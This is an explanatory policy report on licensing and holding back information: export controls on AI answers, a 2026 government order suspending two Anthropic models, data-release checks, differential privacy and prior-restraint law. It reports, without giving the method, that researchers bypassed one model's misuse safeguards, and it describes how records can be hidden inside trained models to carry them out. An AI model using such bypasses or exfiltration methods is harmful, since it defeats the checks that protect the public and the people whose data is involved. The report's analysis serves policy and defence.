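Governments tried to license scientific and security information before AI systems produced much of it. In 2012 the Dutch government decided that Ron Fouchier needed an export licence to send his H5N1 paper to *Science*, because European Union rules controlled exports of technology related to dangerous viruses and the journal was American. Fouchier argued that the rules exempted basic scientific research and information in the public domain. He applied under protest and received the licence that April.

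His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, still challenged the requirement in court. In 2013 a Dutch court sided with the government. It held that the work was not basic research because it had a practical aim, and that building on published methods did not make Fouchier's own methods public. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, because Erasmus already had its licence and had nothing to gain from the case. The courts therefore never settled whether a scientist needs a licence to submit a paper like this to a foreign journal.

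The case exposed a gap in the exemption for public information. A paper is not yet public when its author submits it to a journal, so the author may need permission to take the step that would make the information exempt.

In the second case, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed in 2013 to control items related to intrusion software. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They listed tools for creating and operating intrusion software, and technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

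Security researchers objected that an explanation of how to exploit a flaw could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Anyone reporting a flaw to a software maker abroad might then need a licence. After the Commerce Department proposed American rules in 2015, the objections led the United States to renegotiate with the other members. In 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response.

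That exemption matters for flaw reports like Sorrel's. Suppose the compression library's maintainers live in Germany, and the laboratory had to wait the average 62 days for a licence to send them a report on a serious flaw. If a 30-day disclosure window started when Sorrel found the flaw, the details would become public 32 days before the maintainers received them. If the window started only when the laboratory sent the report, the flaw would stay unfixed for an extra 62 days.

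### Can an AI answer be a controlled export?

The Law Reform Institute's researchers argue that existing law already covers some AI answers. The definitions of technical data and technology depend on what the information is for, not on who or what produced it. A working schematic for a missile guidance system poses the same risk whether an engineer or a model produced it.

To see whether models could produce such information, the institute worked with an ITAR expert who had helped the State Department decide which items ITAR covers. They questioned publicly available models from four leading US developers about several categories of defence article. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

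The institute presents this as a proof of concept. Nobody built the items to check whether the answers were correct, and the results do not show how often a model gives controlled information. The institute also kept the categories secret to avoid helping anyone evade the rules, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. "Probably controlled" was an expert's judgement, not a government ruling, and the article does not explain how the expert ruled out information that was already public. The testers asked plain questions and did not try to get past the models' safeguards, so a determined person would probably have obtained more.

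Models learn largely from public text, so many of their answers repeat public information and are exempt from export controls. The institute gives three reasons why other answers may not be exempt. A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published. Some of its training data may meet the EAR's test for public information but fail ITAR's narrower one. And an answer to one user is not a publication, even if anyone can use the model.

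Sending such an answer to a foreign user is an export. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the sending. Boeing, for example, is the exporter when it ships a part abroad. The institute argues that when a user in China questions an American model, the exporter has to be the company that runs the model, because the user is the recipient and only the company can screen users or block answers. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government need not prove intent, and a company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

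No court has tested this legal argument, and neither department had issued authoritative guidance on it when the article appeared. It also applies only to models that a company hosts, because someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home receives nothing further from the developer.

### Why a model cannot classify its own answers

A company could try to have the model check each answer before sending it. The model would have to determine whether the information is on a control list, whether it is already public, and who is asking.

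Classifying an item usually takes an expert hours of comparing technical details with the regulations. AI may help with this. IAPS's *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification* describes tests of language models sorting items into export categories. The institute called the preliminary results promising but wanted tests with more realistic inputs and more varied items. Classifying a product from a description is also easier than judging a half-finished design spread over a long conversation.

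Deciding whether the information is public means searching for an earlier publication, and failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

The user's identity is the hardest of the three to establish, because users can lie about it or hide their location, and better reasoning won't tell a model their nationality. The same answer might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, count as a deemed export for a South African in the United States, and be forbidden for a Russian in Russia.

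A company that refused every question near a controlled subject would avoid the problem, but it would also turn away students, researchers and ordinary engineers, because the two lists cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields. Unlike a rate cap, an export rule on answers requires judging both the content and the reader.

Companies are more likely to succeed in applying export controls to their own employees, whom they can identify. If a foreign employee obtains controlled information from an internal model, this may count as a deemed export, and internal models often have fewer safeguards than public ones. Universities and defence firms already manage this risk with technology control plans, which combine staff screening, access restrictions, training and audits. An AI laboratory's plan could also include a log of every exchange with its internal models.

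ITAR requires approval for almost any transfer of controlled data to a foreign person. According to an article in Lawfare, this complicates testing AI models for biological risks. For example, a team checking whether Sorrel could help someone turn a pathogen into a weapon might need permission to discuss the results with a foreign colleague.

### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong protections against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer protections and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work.

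Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model anywhere, including the United States, and did not exempt Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company suspended both models for all users, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality.

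Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for particular transactions. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters normally name specific customers, and nobody had seen one this broad.

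The government acted after learning that Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The two sides disagreed about how serious this was, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the method could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method revealed a few minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could find.

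Some critics thought the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. The security researcher Peter Girnus said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

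### Is using a model the same as receiving it?

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

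To apply them, the government had to treat something as an export. Rozenshtein separates three candidates.

| What the government might control | What the customer receives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nothing, because the weights stay on the company's servers | A control would mostly affect the company's foreign staff |
| Individual answers | The answer | Someone has to decide which answers are controlled |
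| Access to the running model | The use of a service | BIS had long treated remote use of software as something other than an export |

The June order targeted access. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that letting a customer use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought the law did not yet cover it.

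The government could reply that access amounts to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. The Harvard essay argues that this reply is weak because the EAR's deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access one.

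A theory based on individual answers would avoid this problem, since the user clearly receives each answer. But Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not identify any dangerous answers or any controlled items that the answers would help someone build.

The order's scope and process also drew objections. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, yet the order covered every foreign person. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether the department had skipped the public notice and interagency consultation that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies. They also asked what evidence and standards it had used, and whether open-weight models had the same abilities.

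Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through a review by several agencies and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. Letters of this kind are fast because they avoid the 30-day referrals that slow ordinary licences, but they also lack the checks those referrals provide.

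### How the order ended

On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent a second that allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained under export controls. The more dangerous version came back first because Anthropic had always limited it to partners it could name. The government had no such list for Fable 5, which had been open to anyone.

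Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, in which he cited BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

The changes Anthropic described have little to do with nationality. The company trained a new misuse classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, faster warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

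The company also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried on that task could do the same.

If that is right, the order kept very little from foreign intelligence services. But the tests come from the company that wanted the order lifted, and they cover only the flaws in one report. Officials may have feared the same method would unlock abilities no other model had. Anthropic says the method did not, and that CAISI's researchers found both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

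Lutnick set no public condition for ending the order, which is a serious defect in a hold on information. The four House members had to ask what the condition was. Anthropic and the government worked one out in daily private talks. That took less than three weeks, much less time than an average licence takes, but it depended on Anthropic being large enough to get the Commerce Secretary's attention.

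Defenders lost access during those weeks too. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the shutdown weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

### The lawsuit and the November rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the 2018 act. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. So no court has decided whether access to a model is an export, and the government could send another such letter. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has the tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process in the President's executive order of 2 June.

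In November 2026, BIS issued a rule on remote access to chips rather than models. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The Remote Access Security Act had still not become law, so WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

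The same rule repealed the EAR's only control on model weights. The Biden administration had introduced that control in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it. The formal repeal did not take effect until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

### What licensing can control

Licensing suits small numbers of valuable transfers between parties the government can find. Companies with American assets have reason to obey. Cadence Design Systems accepted a $95 million penalty in 2025 for exporting chip-design software and hardware to restricted companies in China. Courts also punish leaks of information. One defendant received 15 months in prison for crimes that included fraud and passing Air Force technical data to a foreign national.

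A laboratory like Sorrel's, with a handful of paying customers, could work within such a system if the government licensed each customer instead of each answer. The 26 June letter did roughly this for Mythos 5. ITAR offers a similar model. Its licences are mainly for single exports of defence articles, while its agreements cover defence services and broader transfers of technical data (Congressional Research Service, 2026). An agreement with one foreign customer could include a size cap, so that a customer approved to receive some of Sorrel's protein designs could not receive thousands.

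Enforcement gets harder once the information has reached its recipient. BIS completed 1,840 checks on exported items in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, nearly all after shipment. An inspector can look for a machine at the address on the licence, but can't count the copies of a text file. A company running a closed model is a chokepoint, as the June shutdown showed, so R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes too far in arguing that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint.

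Licensing also sorts people by nationality, which is a poor guide to intent. It would stop a Canadian maintainer from receiving a flaw report while an American criminal with a Sorrel account received the same one. Biological weapons and ransomware are as dangerous in domestic hands as in foreign ones, and export law was never meant to deal with domestic misuse.

Finally, a control on an American system achieves little if a foreign system gives the same answer. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that U.S. export controls therefore cannot stop the spread of frontier AI. The EAR let BIS loosen a control when comparable items are available abroad, but BIS must decide item by item, and a model can produce information in hundreds of categories.

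The abandoned rule on model weights handled this better. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, it exempted published weights and any closed model trained with less computing power than the most powerful published model. A control on a closed model would therefore have lapsed without a new decision once a published model exceeded it in training compute, though computing power is only a rough measure of what a model can do.

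AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, which suggests roughly how long a control on such answers could matter. An average licence application would take up about 30% to 50% of that time.

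## What do the rules for releasing confidential data show?

The rules for releasing confidential data show that having trained staff check everything that leaves through a single exit works at modest volume. But checking each output separately isn't enough, because individually harmless answers can together reveal confidential information. For personal data, statisticians can keep a running total of what all the answers reveal. This depends on a mathematical definition of confidentiality, and nobody has a similar definition of dangerous knowledge.

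### One table on its way out

In a secure research facility, which British researchers call a trusted research environment, approved people can analyse confidential records such as hospital files, but they can take away only results that staff have checked. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) explains that many facilities follow a framework called the Five Safes, which covers the data, the project, the people, the computing environment and, last, the checking of outputs.

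Suppose a researcher is studying overdoses in three towns and asks to take out this invented table of hospital patients.

| Town | Under 40 | 40 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 27 | 61 |
| B | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| C | 41 | 36 | 77 |
| All | 93 | 67 | 160 |

The facility requires at least 10 people in each cell, which is the default in the software that Preen and colleagues built. The Town B cell has only 4, so it fails. If a later table showed that all four patients had HIV, anyone who knew that a neighbour was one of them would learn that the neighbour had HIV.

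Blanking out the 4 doesn't hide it, because 22 − 18 = 4. Blanking out the 18 as well doesn't help, because a reader can work it out from the rest of the column (93 − 34 − 41 = 18). So the researcher merges Towns A and B, which gives 52 younger patients and 31 older ones.

The checker then tests for differencing, which means subtracting one table from another. An earlier paper from the same records counted 29 patients aged 41 and over in Towns A and B. The new table has 31 aged 40 and over, so exactly two patients are 40. The checker rejects the table and asks for every count to be rounded to the nearest 5. The 31 becomes 30, which could stand for any number from 28 to 32, so a reader can tell only that there are between zero and three 40-year-olds.

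| Towns | Under 40 | 40 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| C | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| All | 90 | 65 | 155 |

The totals here are sums of the rounded counts. If the researcher had instead rounded the true total for A and B, 83, the table would have shown 50, 30 and 85. Only a few pairs of true counts fit those three figures, and in all of them the second count is 31 or 32, so most of the protection from rounding would be lost. OpenSAFELY, an Oxford-run platform for research on health records, therefore tells researchers in its *Review process for release requests* to round counts before calculating anything from them.

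The second version passes, and staff send the file to the researcher, after which the facility cannot take it back. At the Office for National Statistics (ONS), two people independently check every output by hand, according to DARE UK's *SOAR*, which describes a trial there.

A minimum count doesn't suit every output. If one company accounts for £95 million of the £100 million in sales reported by 12 companies, the cell passes the minimum of 10 but reveals that company's sales to within about 5%. The software's default test flags a cell when the two largest contributors make up 90% or more of the total. Other outputs fall below the minimum but are safe to release. A zero in a table is often revealing, but it is harmless if it shows only that nobody born without an organ had cancer of that organ. Many facilities therefore let researchers argue for an exception, and the checker decides.

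### How long checking takes, and how well it works

OpenSAFELY received 447 requests for review between July 2021 and October 2022, and the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40, according to the Bennett Institute's *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023). Staff answered 91% of requests within the seven-day target and 49% within two days. The ONS service had a turnaround of five days. OpenSAFELY's figures measure the time to an answer, so a result returned for changes takes longer to release.

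The checking itself is quick. In 75 reviews that staff timed, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour. A result can therefore wait days for a check that takes minutes, and a facility could shorten the wait by adding checkers without making any check less careful. The wait is a conditional hold that ends when the checker decides, and nobody at these facilities expects the delay itself to make a table safer.

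Many rejections have mundane causes. At OpenSAFELY, about 30% of rejections are for unrounded counts and about 25% are for missing context that checkers need to judge the output. These figures do not show how often checkers reject requests.

There is much less evidence on what would happen without any checks. *Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) found good evidence that researchers make mistakes in protecting confidentiality, but little evidence so far on whether a breach would do great damage. It rates the risk from genuine research outputs as very low. So the facilities can show that checkers catch errors, but not how many people those errors would have harmed.

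A few facilities check only a random sample of outputs, or cap how much material a researcher may take out. Green and colleagues write that the effectiveness of such a cap is not known, though it may be sensible where resources are very tight. So a field with long experience of guarding data treats a size cap mainly as a substitute for checking when resources are short.

### Software that helps the checkers

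Preen and colleagues developed SACRO (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) because staff shortages are holding back the growth of secure facilities. A researcher adds "acro" before the usual command for making a table. The software makes the table, runs the disclosure tests, and reports which cells fail and why. The researcher can then fix the table, or keep it and ask for an exception, before a person at the facility sees it.

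SACRO would flag the 4 in the overdose table. It would miss the two 40-year-olds because it does not compare one table with another. To make that comparison, someone would have to find every earlier output that might matter, and facilities often have no clear rules for such comparisons. A "pass" therefore means only that the output has met the minimum tests, and a person still decides whether to release it.

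*Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes a case study from the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland. Staff there ran the software on past projects and found that it was as accurate as a human checker. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the case study gives no counts of errors caught or missed and the staff were working closely with the developers. The UK Data Service's *SOCRATES* describes later tests of semi-automated checking at larger services, including the ONS and the UK Data Service itself, whose pilot is due to run until October 2026.

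### Exporting a trained model

A checker can't read a trained model the way they can read a table, because the model may consist of millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. Those numbers can still contain traces of the records used to train it. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* describes how this can happen accidentally, when a model fits its training data too closely, or deliberately, when a malicious researcher hides records in a model to take them out secretly. An outsider may also be able to work out who was in the training data, which reveals a diagnosis if everyone in the data had the same disease.

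If someone can recover records from a model, the model itself may count as personal data, which would bring it under data protection law. The facility would then have to treat the model file more like a patient database than like a graph.

GRAIMATTER, a British project, drew up recommendations for facilities that receive requests to export models. The recommendations cover open-source tools for measuring and reducing the risk of disclosure, technical and legal controls for each of the Five Safes, and training (Jefferson, 2022, *GRAIMatter*).

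*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes one such tool, which runs simulated attacks on a finished model before release and measures what they recover. It can also assess some risks before training, so researchers can avoid training a model that the facility would probably refuse to release. Smith and colleagues could accurately predict which models built from decision trees (chains of simple questions) were unnecessarily risky. The risk was only weakly related to how well a model did its job, so a researcher may be able to choose a safer model with little loss of performance. They had not yet extended these predictions to more complex models.

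Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023) found in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* that few of these facilities supported model training, partly because staff lacked guidance on what they could safely release.

A facility could instead keep the model inside and let people send it questions. Each answer would be small enough to check, but together the answers could still reveal the records.

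### Why the total matters

Suppose a database holds the incomes of Ann, Ben and Cara, but releases only the total for any two of them. Ann and Ben earn £50,000 between them, Ben and Cara £70,000, and Ann and Cara £60,000. No single total reveals anyone's income. But the three totals add up to £180,000 and count everyone twice, so the three people earn £90,000 between them. Subtracting Ann and Ben's £50,000 leaves £40,000 for Cara, and the other two incomes can be worked out the same way.

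Small errors in the answers to questions about a confidential database don't prevent an attacker from reconstructing it. *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) models a database as one yes-or-no entry for each of n people. Each question picks a group and asks how many of its members have a "yes". If the errors are much smaller than √n, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct almost all the entries. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so answers that are wrong by two or three people give little protection.

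Anyone who gets too many sufficiently accurate answers can rebuild the database. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* notes that a standard textbook calls this the Fundamental Law of Information Recovery. Every answer in such an attack could cover thousands of people and easily pass the minimum count, so no rule applied to one output at a time can stop it. The attack requires many questions about overlapping groups of the same people. A researcher who takes out a dozen tables is unlikely to have nearly enough answers, but a national census publishes a vast number of figures about one population.

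### A budget for privacy

Differential privacy, which grew out of this result, limits the total. The idea, in Microsoft's *Database Privacy*, is that a system should behave in essentially the same way whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Formally, for every possible result,

P(result with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

and the same holds with the two sides swapped. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much an answer can reveal about one person. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any result by about 10% at most. To achieve this for a count, the system adds a random error that averages about 1/ε people.

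Under a rule called basic composition, the costs of separate answers add up. If the whole budget is 1 and each query costs 0.1, the system can answer ten:

10 × 0.1 = 1

An eleventh answer would bring the total to 1.1, so the system refuses it. Together, the ten answers can change the probability of any set of results by a factor of at most e¹, or about 2.7. The same budget could allow more answers if each were less accurate.

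| Queries allowed | Cost of each | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 1 person |
| 10 | 0.1 | about 10 people |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 100 people |

With ten queries, the count of 160 overdose patients would still be useful, but the count of 31 older patients in Towns A and B might be reported as 20 or 45.

A privacy budget is stricter than a rate cap because it never refills. A cap of ten queries a month would allow 120 in a year, with a total privacy loss of 12 for the same records. Everyone who queries the records also shares one budget, because if two researchers each had a budget of 1 and compared their answers, the combined privacy loss for a single patient could reach 2.

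Someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for how much privacy, because the mathematics does not determine how large the privacy budget should be. In the United States, that decision became a political fight.

### The dispute over the 2020 census

US law requires the Census Bureau to keep people anonymous in what it publishes. For the 2020 census, the bureau adopted differential privacy because faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics. It added noise to the detailed local data that states use to draw voting districts, but not to the state populations used to divide House seats among the states.

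Montana Public Radio's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that early tests alarmed many people who relied on the local data. Their worry was reasonable, since an error of ten people hardly matters in a city of a million but is 5% of a county of 200. Alabama sued to block the method, but the case was later dropped. Mapmakers across the country used the noisy data.

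A different complaint then spread, with Senator Jim Banks of Indiana claiming in October 2025 that the privacy method had miscounted state populations and given Democrats extra seats. It could not have done so, because it added no noise to the state totals. Steven Ruggles, who directs a large population database at the University of Minnesota, said in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes* that the adjustments were far too small to affect how seats were divided.

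On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned noise in an order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). The ban also covers older techniques such as swapping records between places. The bureau must now prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding or merging groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The department argued that noise had undermined public confidence in its statistics. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters find the older methods more transparent and easier to understand.

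Critics reply that the alternative to noisy data is less data, not perfect data. John Abowd, who led the Census Bureau's move to differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find coarsened data unusable. The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) predicts less privacy, less usable data, or both. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the bureau accepts that the permitted methods can reduce detail, especially for small areas and groups. It plans to publish sample data for the 2030 census in mid-2027 for public comment.

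Publication delays have already begun. Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo* reported in November 2026 that the bureau had published the 2025 results of its main annual survey at the end of October, six weeks late, and that the next batch, normally due in December, had no release date.

Coarsening can also protect people, because it amounts to answering fewer and vaguer questions, but the bureau loses its running total of the privacy risk. Its noise method quantified the worst-case risk and let the bureau report the effect on accuracy more openly than in earlier censuses, according to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce’s Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*. That openness may have made the method easier to criticize, since readers notice an error in a published figure more readily than a missing table.

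### What carries over to AI outputs

Sorrel's laboratory could copy much of the procedure by sending every report through one exit, where a trained person who did not request it checks it. Green and colleagues advise checkers to look only for disclosure risk and to leave the quality of the statistics to the researchers. Sorrel's checkers could likewise ask whether a report contains more than the recipient needs, and leave the maintainers to judge the proposed patch.

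The test for differencing also applies to AI outputs. Suppose Sorrel tells one customer which folder of the compression library contains a flaw, tells a second which function to examine, and tells a third what kind of file triggers the error. A checker who saw only one of these reports might approve it, even though the three together would lead an attacker to the flaw. The laboratory would need a record of everything it had released about each flaw to any customer, just as a privacy budget applies to a dataset across everyone who queries it.

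Volume is a bigger obstacle. OpenSAFELY handled 447 requests in 16 months. If Sorrel wrote 1,000 reports a day and two people each spent ten minutes checking every report, the work would take 333 hours a day and require about 42 full-time staff. That doesn't include the time needed to check how the reports fit together. As Naito's inequality implies, the method suits a laboratory with few customers.

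The privacy budget itself does not transfer to AI outputs in high-risk fields. Confidentiality can be tested precisely by removing one person's record and measuring how much the results can change. Software can apply that test without knowing who will read the answer or why. A dangerous protein sequence contains no such record, and the harm it could do depends on the reader's skill, equipment and intentions, not on its length.

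The laboratory could invent a scale on which each hint about a flaw counts as 0.1, and stop giving hints when the total reaches 1. This would limit the number of hints but would not guarantee any limit on harm, because no theorem shows that ten hints do at most ten times the harm of one. For example, nine hints might be useless to an attacker until a tenth made the attack possible.

Adding random noise to outputs is no substitute either. A count that is off by ten people can still guide a health service, because the researcher wants to know about the group and not any one patient. But a customer who orders an enzyme wants an exact sequence, and random changes could ruin it for honest and dishonest buyers alike.

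## Who may order a hold on information, and within what legal limits?

In the United States, a developer may hold back its own system's output, and customers may agree to a hold by contract. The government needs an exceptional reason to stop anyone else from publishing, though it has more power over people who apply for patents or have signed secrecy agreements. The June 2026 executive order on advanced AI sets up a voluntary process for whole models and does not delay individual answers.

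### Three kinds of hold

Suppose Sorrel writes a report on a flaw in the compression library. The laboratory can keep the report for 30 days without asking anyone, because the constitutional right to free speech restricts the government, not private companies. A customer who has paid for the report can object only if the laboratory promised to deliver it sooner.

If the customer publishes the report early, the laboratory can close the account or sue for breach of contract. But the contract doesn't bind a second security firm that finds the same flaw.

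A government order can bind people who never agreed to it, and officials can enforce it with fines or prison. American courts therefore examine such an order much more strictly than a company's own decision to hold back information.

### Prior restraint and the film censors

A prior restraint is an official order that forbids speech before it takes place. Courts strongly presume that such an order is unconstitutional. In 1971 the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost because it could not justify the restraint (Nestor 2026, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*). One exception judges have long accepted is that a government at war may stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troop ships.

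The U.S. Supreme Court set the procedure for advance approval in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit films to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it, and the state convicted him, although it conceded the board would have licensed the film.

The justices reversed the conviction. The board had no deadline, and an exhibitor who disagreed had to sue. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling took four months and the final one took six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the board in every reported case, so exhibitors who couldn't afford to sue had probably given up films they had a right to show.

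Under Freedman, a system of advance approval needs three safeguards:

- Within a short period fixed in advance, the censor must either approve the film or go to court.
- The censor must prove that the law does not protect the film.
- The court must decide promptly, and until then any restraint may only keep things as they are.

The justices set no exact time limits. They pointed to New York's procedure for obscene books, which provided for a hearing one day after the two sides had stated their cases and a ruling within two days after the hearing ended.

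A government that wanted to hold AI outputs under these rules would need many judges. If Sorrel wrote 1,000 reports a day and officials objected to 1% of them, they would have to start ten court cases a day, or about 3,650 a year.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine. The government learned of it when an editor sent the Department of Energy a copy to check for accuracy. Officials offered to help rewrite the parts they considered secret. The magazine replied that it would publish unless the government promptly obtained a court order.

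Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March. According to the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), he planned a hearing for a week later but postponed it at both sides' request to 26 March. That day he issued an injunction against publishing the technical passages. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* describes it as one of the few American court decisions to block a story's publication.

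Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time in developing a hydrogen bomb by helping it avoid dead ends, though he did not believe anyone could use it to build one in a basement. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a court could correct that later, whereas wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

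According to EBSCO, the experts agreed that the article was accurate but disagreed about how much harm it could do. The defendants said that all of it came from public sources. The government replied that it could restrain even public information if someone combined the pieces into something dangerous. Warren found ideas in the article that he could not find in public sources, so he did not have to rely on the government's argument alone. That argument could also apply to AI answers assembled from public facts, but no appeals court ruled on it in this case.

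In September 1979 the Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, published a letter by Charles Hansen that contained much of the same information as Morland's article. The government then dropped the case. The article appeared in the magazine's November issue, and independent experts argued that it contained no secret, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*.

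The restraint had lasted about six months. The government went to court and carried the burden of proof, as Freedman requires of censors, but the injunction had no end date. It also bound only the magazine, its editors and Morland, so it did not stop Hansen. An order against Sorrel's laboratory would likewise not bind anyone who found the same flaw with another model.

### Secret patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government order an inventor not to disclose an invention described in a patent application. Staff at the Patent Office compare new applications with a list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence agency or another agency. If the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the inventor may not discuss the invention and the office will not issue the patent. An inventor who breaks the order can face a fine, up to two years in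 prison and the loss of the patent.

The current list is classified. A 1971 version included solar generators and inflatable boats, so an inventor could easily have been caught by surprise. In peacetime the government has to renew each order every year, but orders seldom end, according to Patent Office figures collected by Aftergood in *Invention Secrecy Activity*.

| Fiscal year | New orders | Of these, on private inventors | Orders lifted | In effect at year's end |
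|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |

At the 2024 rate, lifting all existing orders would take more than 160 years. For fiscal 2025, a speaker in the video *Your patent sucks* reports 6,543 orders in effect and 18 new orders on private inventors, but the video is a weaker source than the office's own figures.

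Most orders go to the government's own inventors and contractors. A private inventor can petition the agency and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may have to argue without knowing the agency's objection. The inventor can also claim compensation, a right that a 1980 congressional report called "more illusory than real".

Challenging an order on free-speech grounds is harder still. Nestor describes inventors named Damnjanovic who had developed a defence against heat-seeking missiles and sued the Air Force over a secrecy order. The Air Force had lifted the order, and it persuaded the court that the inventors could no longer challenge it because the injury was in the past. If they had sued earlier, the government could have tried to keep the evidence out of court as a state secret. Nestor accepts that the act as a whole may be constitutional but thinks some private inventors would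 have a strong case against it.

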